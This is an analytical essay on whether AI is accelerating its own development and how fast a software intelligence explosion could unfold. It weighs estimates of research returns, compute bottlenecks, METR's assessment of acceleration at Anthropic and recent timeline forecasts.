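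The new workforce could be large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate its size from the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a company's chips can produce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research problems that take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models, and it counts all the chips that now serve customers. Even so, a thousandfold rise in research input with λ at 0.6 would make progress 63 times faster if nothing else held research back.

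### What past progress implies about *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* by comparing how fast software in a field has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published figures and adds his own. The chess estimate comes from Erdil and colleagues, and those for computer vision and for training language models come from Ho and Whitfill. The last column gives the idealised run-up if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes three months.

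| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Run-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | None: progress slows |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 68 months |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 23 months |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 11 months |

The central estimates therefore run from a loop that dies out to a takeoff of less than a year, and every range except the last includes 1. These data alone don't justify confidence about the speed of takeoff.

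Chan and colleagues work through a case near the middle. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates over three fields gives them λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace of software improvements that reduce the computation needed for training, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as it is now.

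By that point software has improved about 370-fold, which would have taken 38 months at today's pace. A gain that large isn't absurd, since the computation needed to match GPT-2 on one simple measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). But λ = 1.40 is odd, because doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast. Most economists assume that crowding keeps λ at or below 1. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17.

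A more serious problem is that AI companies were rapidly buying chips while they made this progress. The estimates may credit researchers with some gains that came from the chips, in which case *r* would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing. Tadepalli, for example, divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues would instead average the growth of staff and computing power, weighted by what companies spend on each. They cite estimates that researchers account for about a third of the cost of developing a model and that the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year. On those rough figures, research input grew about threefold a year, which lowers Tadepalli's estimate of *r* from 1.07 to about 0.85.

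Chan and colleagues also give reasons why *r* could be higher than the estimates. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, although one brilliant researcher may be able to do what no number of mediocre researchers can. No one has yet reliably estimated the size of any of these corrections.

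### How many years in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, vary the main unknowns in one simulation: the size of the initial jump, the value of *r*, and the distance between the first fully automated researchers and the limits of software. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. The recent pace includes the contribution of new chips, so software alone would have to deliver progress that used to need both.

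Three years of progress is roughly the gap between the first version of ChatGPT and the coding agents of late 2025. Governments and companies would find it very hard to keep up with that much progress in twelve months. It might not lead all the way to superintelligence, though ten years of progress in one year probably would. Both probabilities assume that AI has already automated its own research, and they depend on judgements about all three unknowns, especially the limits of software, for which there is hardly any evidence.

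### Explosions before full automation

The simple equation treats research as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

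An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the tasks left to people still hold up the work. If only capability improves, the same chips supply the same total amount of AI labour, spread over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and the lower of the two determines the outcome. In this model, an explosion can happen even though AI never automates every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

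Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and 49% produced an explosion. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

The rate of efficiency progress is the most important unknown, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, whereas knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. AI companies could narrow the range of estimates considerably by publishing how much computation each successive model needs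 for the same tasks.

The capability estimate is weaker than it looks because it relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks vary in length the same way METR's tasks do, and that AI can do everything shorter than its horizon and nothing longer. Under those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Seven doublings, which would take the horizon from 16 hours to a work-year, would leave people with less than 0.2% of what they do now. If tasks are hard to automate because they are messy or require inside knowledge, rather than because they are long, capability could be the slower of the two.

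Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself. They multiply three effects: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much more capable AI becomes when software improves, and how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. A product above 1 means progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding chips and people. For this to happen, they say, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

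They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came out, which is below the 15% threshold. Compounding widens the gap: over ten points, productivity grows 2.4 times at 9% and fourfold at 15%. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, but that it has been getting stronger. The 9% is a rough calculation from reports of how much faster AI makes engineers, and speeding up engineers doesn't speed up all of research by the same amount. If the reports exaggerate, as self-reports of this kind often do, the true figure is further below the threshold.

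The speed of AI progress alone is not enough to determine whether that progress is amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, for instance because researchers were very productive to begin with, and that it can start to amplify itself before anyone notices an acceleration. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the field as a whole can cross the threshold for self-amplification when no single company has.

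### What could slow the loop down

A shortage of computing power for experiments would probably slow progress the most. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can train only so many models a month, however many automated researchers there are. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs 10%.

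The usual reply is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. They already predict how large models will perform by extrapolating from small ones, and better researchers would waste fewer runs. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help in that case, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final model by the same factor. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow this way. Tadepalli's simulations omit this problem, so his 49% is too high if the problem is serious.

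Retraining also takes time. The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, but an AI with a better design has to exist before it can do any research, and a large training run can take three months or more. A ten-month run-up has room for at most three. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time to complete one loop the generation time. He proves that capability can't become infinite by any particular date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, which he considers very unlikely.

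This result doesn't rule out a sharp takeoff. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a version of the loop in which improvements take effect only after a fixed delay. Progress in their model never becomes infinite, but in the long run the total number of doublings still multiplies by *r* in every delay period. With a three-month delay and an *r* of 1.4, that total grows almost fourfold a year.

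Developers can also shorten the cycle by improving an existing model many times without training a new one from scratch, or by making training more efficient. Ord doubts that the quickest cycles can sustain progress on their own. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains soon run out. He thinks it is plausible that progress would accelerate while generation times fall, then continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

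The equation already accounts for diminishing returns through β, so they aren't a further objection to an estimate of *r* above 1. But it also assumes that β stays the same, and *r* has to fall below 1 eventually because software can't improve forever. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to happen unevenly and to produce "growth spurts". If code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no researcher can more than double its speed. Similarly, if training has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one, even making that step free would only halve the total cost. Early gains are likely to come from work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and the loop may stall there unless AI also gets better at designing new kinds of model.

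Some tasks may be impossible to automate. If people still have to do 10% of the work and no other work can substitute for it, research can speed up at most tenfold, because every researcher can move to that 10% but none can do it any faster. Tadepalli's central assumption is that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, in which case the same 10% allows a speed-up of more than 360-fold. Davidson and several economists have shown that, when AI also improves hardware, fast enough automation can in principle overcome these bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues accept that result but point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they matter.

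Slow physical industry would delay the effects of the feedback loop more than the loop itself, because better software runs on chips that already exist. A company can use an improvement without building anything, which is why people who expect a sharp takeoff concentrate on software. Factories, laboratories and clinical trials would still limit how quickly the resulting AI could change other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI will pack a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but unevenly. Mathematics and computer science would move fastest, while particle physics and drug development would lag because their experiments are slow or expensive.

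AI might improve just as unevenly, because it learns fastest on problems that a computer can grade. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow explosion possible, in which AI becomes vastly better at improving algorithms and at similar problems with checkable answers, but not at most of the work people pay for. In that case, a company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher years before it has a TED-AI.

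If software alone isn't enough, the slower loop through chips and factories that Cotra describes could take over. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that this loop could also become very fast.

These limits are better reasons to expect a takeoff lasting one to several years than to expect no acceleration. Experiments and retraining limit how fast each round of improvement can go, and tasks that are hard to automate limit how far the feedback loop can go. The case for a takeoff within a few months depends on a large initial jump or a high *r*, and also on small experiments being nearly as informative as large ones.

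### A new kind of algorithm

Progress could be sudden without a long chain of improvements. Yudkowsky has argued since his debate with Hanson that a small group might find an algorithm so much better than existing ones that AI goes from unimpressive to superhuman on ordinary hardware. In that case *r* would hardly matter, because the speed would come from the algorithm.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gives the most developed recent argument that progress would be sudden in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from a method closer to the way the human brain learns, not from language models. This method would need very little computing power by the standards of today's AI companies. He guesses that once it did anything impressive, getting to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of work, which thirty people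 could finish within a year without any help from AI.

His main evidence is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. People with essentially the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors have invented writing, calculus and spacecraft. So a general and efficient learning algorithm exists, and it didn't need a new design for each subject.

Christiano's objection to sudden jumps, that a worse version should come first and already be useful, applies here too. Byrnes answers that language models are useful early because they imitate what people have written. A system that has to work everything out for itself can't do much until it is good at working things out, and by then most of the hard work is done. Early versions would look poor beside existing language models, so they would attract little attention or investment.

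This is coherent, but the brain only shows that such an algorithm is possible, not that engineers could perfect one in a few person-years. Little in the history of machine learning suggests they could. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought large gains to models trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains to those trained with little. If the next big idea is similar, only companies with enormous data centres will be able to exploit it, and they will probably do so in stages.

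If Byrnes is right about the algorithm, his takeoff would be extremely sharp for the reason Kokotajlo gives: the chips would already be there.

But this route gives no particular reason to expect the discovery soon. METR's time horizons and companies' revenues track the progress of language models, but don't measure how close anyone is to an idea that nobody has had. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that it would take 5 to 25 years. Someone who shares Tsvi's doubts about current methods could therefore expect both a distant date and a very sharp takeoff.

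The date could still come sooner if language models turn out to be good at looking for new algorithms. This wouldn't require an *r* above 1, because even a software loop that was going to fizzle out might first find an algorithm that makes the loop unnecessary.

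## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI could speed up AI research long before it can do that research alone. If it already makes researchers much more productive, new models should be improving faster than they used to. Outsiders have found this hard to check because AI companies hold most of the relevant data.

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR look at its data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and that this is probably mostly because of AI.

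This doubling measures acceleration, which is how much faster AI capabilities as a whole are improving than before. Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about twelvefold, where uplift is how much more productive AI makes an individual researcher or engineer. The two figures don't conflict, because they measure different things.

### What METR measured

METR staff carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces their summary of the evidence (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, past efficiency gains, headcount, the amount of code written, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

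The central measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that the index uses item response theory, a technique that examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. Every model has an ability *C* and every benchmark has a difficulty *D*. The usual formula is

expected score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic function that METR also uses for time horizons, and *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. A model can get a place on the scale without taking every test, and the scale can continue upwards after models have mastered the older benchmarks.

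Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It shares few scores with Epoch AI's public data, so the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the index against time and fits a trend made of two straight segments. The acceleration is the slope of the later segment divided by the slope of the earlier one. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR estimates that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

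The 1.9 figure is an average for the year, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still rising at the end. If the pace had climbed evenly from 1 to 2.8, the average would be about the same, but Anthropic would now be moving almost three times as fast as before.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished between July and October, and an unreleased model from 2022. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

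METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index. Most of the staff on the project now think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and the team still disagrees to some extent.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

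METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get the acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. Other possible explanations include better training methods, better data and more staff. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else for about 0.2, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

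People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. So the study is evidence about the early part of the feedback loop, when people are involved at every stage, and doesn't measure the jump in research input that might follow full automation.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a serious limit on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. This is potentially the most important finding for the speed of a takeoff, since a shortage of compute for experiments is one of the best reasons to expect the loop to slow down. But it is also one of the weakest findings. METR's understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident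 in its current view. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how good it is. And even if no bottleneck appears within 12 months, one could still appear in the second or third year.

### How twelvefold uplift fits with twofold acceleration

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. In October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that researchers gave a median estimate of 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

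METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. Even if every answer were right, Anthropic as a whole wouldn't be moving 12 times as fast.

AI can make a researcher much faster at some tasks without speeding up their work as much overall. Suppose it makes them 12 times as fast at tasks that used to fill 60% of the week. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the old week's work now takes 40% + 60%/12, or 45%, of the time, and the researcher is only about 2.2 times as fast overall. People also do more of a task when it takes less time. Someone who can run twelve analyses in the time of one will run some that weren't worth doing before, so the value of their output rises less than twelvefold.

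Even a true twelvefold uplift in labour would raise a company's total research input by much less, because research needs compute as well as people. If labour has a weight of one third in research input, the cost share Cunningham and colleagues cited, and the stock of chips is fixed, then multiplying labour by 12 multiplies research input by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

Models also improve through larger training runs, which AI assistants do little to speed up. If research and larger runs each accounted for half of earlier progress, and research is now 2.3 times as fast, total progress is (2.3 + 1)/2, or about 1.6, times as fast. So an uplift of 12 is easily compatible with an acceleration of 1.9.

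The same arithmetic makes it hard to accept the acceleration while dismissing the polls. With an uplift of 4, total progress would be only 1.3 times as fast. For AI to make it 1.7 times as fast, as METR's central figures imply, the uplift would have to be about 14. The required uplift falls to about 6 if labour has a weight of one half instead of one third, and lower still if AI helps researchers get more out of each experiment. These weights are guesses, but the calculation shows that AI can't explain most of a doubling unless real uplift is large or labour matters more than its share of costs suggests.

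### What is known about real uplift

Surveys outside Anthropic give lower figures. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI multiplied the value of their work. They answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group it studied. METR suspects this is because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

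Experiments would avoid the problem of self-reports, but they are becoming harder to run. METR has tried to measure uplift by having developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. In its February update, METR (2026) quotes a developer who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. If many developers do this, the experiment leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most, and the measured uplift is too low. The bias probably grows as AI improves, because working without it becomes more unpleasant.

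Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

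Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless thinks the amount of code is informative. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. For example, in a common model where coding has a weight of one half in a researcher's output, eight times as much code multiplies that output by 8^(1/2), or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The obvious weakness is the assumption about quality and concision, since AI often writes more lines than a task needs, and people may keep code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing.

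An uplift of around two by mid-2026 therefore seems quite plausible given the evidence. It has probably risen since, though nobody has shown that it is anywhere near 12.

### Redactions and conflicts of interest

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

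As a result, readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together. Other experts with the same access might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his statement. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within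 weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

That policy contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

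She may be right, but the index doesn't settle the matter. The central estimate is slightly below 2, the confidence interval begins at 1.5, and METR compares the new pace with the whole earlier trend rather than with its fastest sustained stretch. The S-1 is a useful separate statement because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors, but lawyers also list unlikely risks in such documents for the same reason.

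METR has some conflicts of interest. Its *Featured Research* discloses that METR takes no payment for its assessments, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses in its research and engineering. METR also needs companies' goodwill to get this kind of access again. Its donors have an interest in the subject too. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement, and a finding that such improvement had begun would make that work look more urgent.

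Anthropic's motives are mixed. It invited METR to do the assessment while preparing what could be the largest share offering ever, and investors may like a company whose product speeds up its own development. But such a finding also attracts regulators, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress during the assessment.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusions about automated research. It objected to the staff survey's small sample and wording, and to an argument that didn't account for how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. In an August report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).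 METR reviewed that report and concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's expectations don't seem to have biased its result either. According to thezvi, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Several people shortened their timelines after reading the study.

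### Other explanations for the faster pace

Sceptics can accept METR's measurements and still doubt that AI is the main cause. The ratio of 1.9 would be too high if the earlier pace was unusually slow, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 30% faster than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

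A slow baseline could plausibly reflect slower progress before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration since 2023 and found strong evidence of it in three: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For each measure, several other curves also fitted well, so Epoch couldn't give a precise growth rate.

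METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, whereas Anthropic's leading models since October 2025 have all been reasoning models. The earlier slope therefore includes both kinds of model, while the later one includes only reasoning models, which improve faster. Some of the 1.9 could come from this change in training method, which human researchers developed when AI contributed far less to their work. METR had much more detailed data than Epoch and still attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but the redactions prevent readers from following its reasoning on this point.

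One exceptional model may also be distorting the trend. Before METR's study, Todd argued that Mythos Preview was a single data point, that AI was probably not making researchers productive enough to explain it, and that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Claude Opus 4.7, the next model in Anthropic's Opus series, returned to the older trend. Even thezvi, who finds METR's result unsurprising, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace.

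The unreleased models are the best answer to this, because their scores are so high that a single step no longer fits the data well. But one company trained all three within a few months, so they probably share many ingredients and aren't independent confirmations.

It is also unclear what the index measures. Like METR's time horizons, it mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on the rest of research. It could also understate progress, since METR found evidence that the index has sometimes grown less than AI's effects on real work. METR also notes that some growth rates have risen again recently, which an average for the year would partly hide.

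A similar measurement at another company would help. OpenAI's researchers also use capable coding agents, so if these tools are enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI's models should show a comparable acceleration. A small acceleration would make it more likely that part of Anthropic's comes from something specific to Anthropic.

Even that result wouldn't be decisive. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so its baseline may have been faster, which would make the same current pace look like a smaller acceleration. Anthropic may also rely more on AI in its research.

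### What 2027 could settle

If Anthropic keeps measuring its models in the same way, the next year's results should show whether the speedup is a temporary burst, a lasting faster pace or a self-reinforcing acceleration. The table shows how much progress each would produce, based on METR's judgement that Anthropic is now moving about twice as fast as before.

| What is happening | Progress from October 2026 to October 2027, in years at the old rate |
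|---|---|
| Temporary gains that have ended | about 1 |
| A lasting, constant faster pace | about 2 |
| A pace that doubles again during the year | about 3 |

A result near 1 would favour the sceptics. Researchers will be using better AI in 2027 than in 2026, so if AI caused most of the doubling, the pace shouldn't fall back. Two years of progress would show that the gain had lasted, but would be weak evidence of its cause, since reasoning models could also have made progress permanently faster. Three years would be much harder to explain by a past change of method.

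The last two rows will be hard to tell apart. With about a year of data, METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a measured 2.4 in 2027 could fit either row. Knowing whether the second half of the year was faster than the first would help.

Growth in compute could also make the result hard to interpret. If Anthropic spends the money from its share offering on much larger training runs, its models might improve three times as fast without any extra help from AI. METR or someone else with inside access would have to check again that training compute hadn't grown faster than before.

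Outsiders will be able to test part of the claim as Anthropic releases models at least as capable as those METR saw. Epoch's public index should then show the same steeper rise. If it doesn't, Anthropic's internal benchmarks were probably measuring something narrower than general progress. If models from OpenAI and Google show a similar rise, causes specific to Anthropic will be less likely.

A company could test AI's contribution most directly by randomly assigning comparable research projects to teams with its newest models and teams with year-old models. The projects would have to be long enough to include experiments and false starts, so that the trial measured more than coding speed. It would be expensive, and METR's experience with developers suggests that many researchers would try to avoid being assigned the older models.

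## What probability researchers give to both at once

Someone can think that AI will probably automate AI research soon, and that the takeoff will probably be sharp if it does, and still think that the two probably won't both happen. The probability of both is a product:

P(soon and sudden) = P(soon) × P(sudden, given soon)

If each factor is 60%, the product is only 36%.

The probability of a sharp takeoff given that it starts soon can differ greatly from the overall probability of a sharp takeoff. Suppose a forecaster puts 40% on AI automating AI research by the end of 2028, and 50% on a sharp takeoff if that happens. The joint probability is 20%. If the forecaster gives a later takeoff only a one in six chance of being sharp, the overall probability of a sharp takeoff is 30%, with 20 points from early starts and 10 from late ones. Multiplying 40% by that 30% would give 12%, which understates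 the joint probability.

If the forecaster published only the 40% and the 30%, readers couldn't work out the 20%, because those two figures are consistent with any joint probability from 0% (if only late takeoffs can be sharp) to 30% (if only early ones can).

A predicted date for superintelligence implies a fast takeoff only if the date is too close to leave time for a slow one. Superintelligence in early 2030, for example, could come three years after automated research or six months after it.

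### Why date and speed tend to move together

Short timelines and a sharp takeoff partly share a cause. The more AI helps researchers, the sooner it can replace them and the more each improvement contributes to the next. The AI Futures Project's simulations also link the two.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's study of Anthropic is strong evidence for short AI timelines and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. He reaches the second conclusion by dividing the feedback loop that would drive an explosion into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

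He now thinks better AI adds much more labour than he used to believe. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index, and he would have expected that much extra labour to require a far larger gain.

He changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour adds to total effort. The doubled pace counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that compute caps the pace at several times today's. If the cap were five times the old pace, ten years of progress would take two. METR's study also doesn't rule out that many new algorithms work only at larger scales, in which case progress on a fixed stock of chips could be much slower.

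Davidson also thinks research effort produces somewhat more progress than he had assumed, because causes other than AI seem to have contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. This makes it harder to accept the faster pace while dismissing the feedback loop. If AI didn't add much labour, and Anthropic's hiring and experiments didn't grow faster than before, then each unit of research effort must be producing more progress, which would also strengthen the loop.

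So people who moved their dates forward because of METR's study should also have become more confident in a sharp takeoff. Davidson did, but he finds the evidence far from overwhelming and thinks takeoff could still be either sharp or gradual.

Short timelines could also come without a sharp takeoff, or a sharp takeoff without short timelines. Compute might become a serious limit only after AI has taken over the research, in which case automation would come early but progress would then speed up only modestly. A later takeoff would start with far more chips, which could make it sharper. And if Byrnes is right, the sharpest takeoff depends on a new algorithm that may be decades away. The evidence from 2026 still favours a positive link between the two, because most of it concerns AI speeding up research, but nobody has measured how strong the link is.

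### Forecasts after METR's study

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland's median was around 2030.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

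METR's study was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's part of the speed-up, about 1.7-fold, is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. In December 2025, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, they had moved their forecast for full coding automation three to five years later than in their earlier model, largely because they expected AI to help less before that point. METR's study suggests that this change was a mistake.

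They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
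| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on the same sources, METR's study and Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its capability index overstates recent progress, several of these dates are too early.

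The February date also depends on METR's central estimate being exact, although METR considers a much smaller speed-up possible. When uncertain evidence contradicts a forecast, the usual response is to doubt both. Suppose a forecaster gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and a study like METR's would report such a speed-up 50% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the study, the forecaster should give the speed-up a probability of about 17%.

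The modellers may reasonably think their 4% was too low to begin with, since benchmarks and their own experience had also suggested faster progress. But they haven't yet established what was wrong with the model. A large change was justified, though one redacted study of one company seems too little to support much confidence in a particular year.

The TED-AI forecast implies a speed as well as a date. If no Superhuman AI Researcher existed in November 2026 and TED-AI arrives before 2028, the step from one to the other takes at most about 14 months. The 35–65% is therefore close to a joint probability of short timelines and a sharp takeoff, although it leaves out the step from TED-AI to superintelligence.

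### Christiano's one in three

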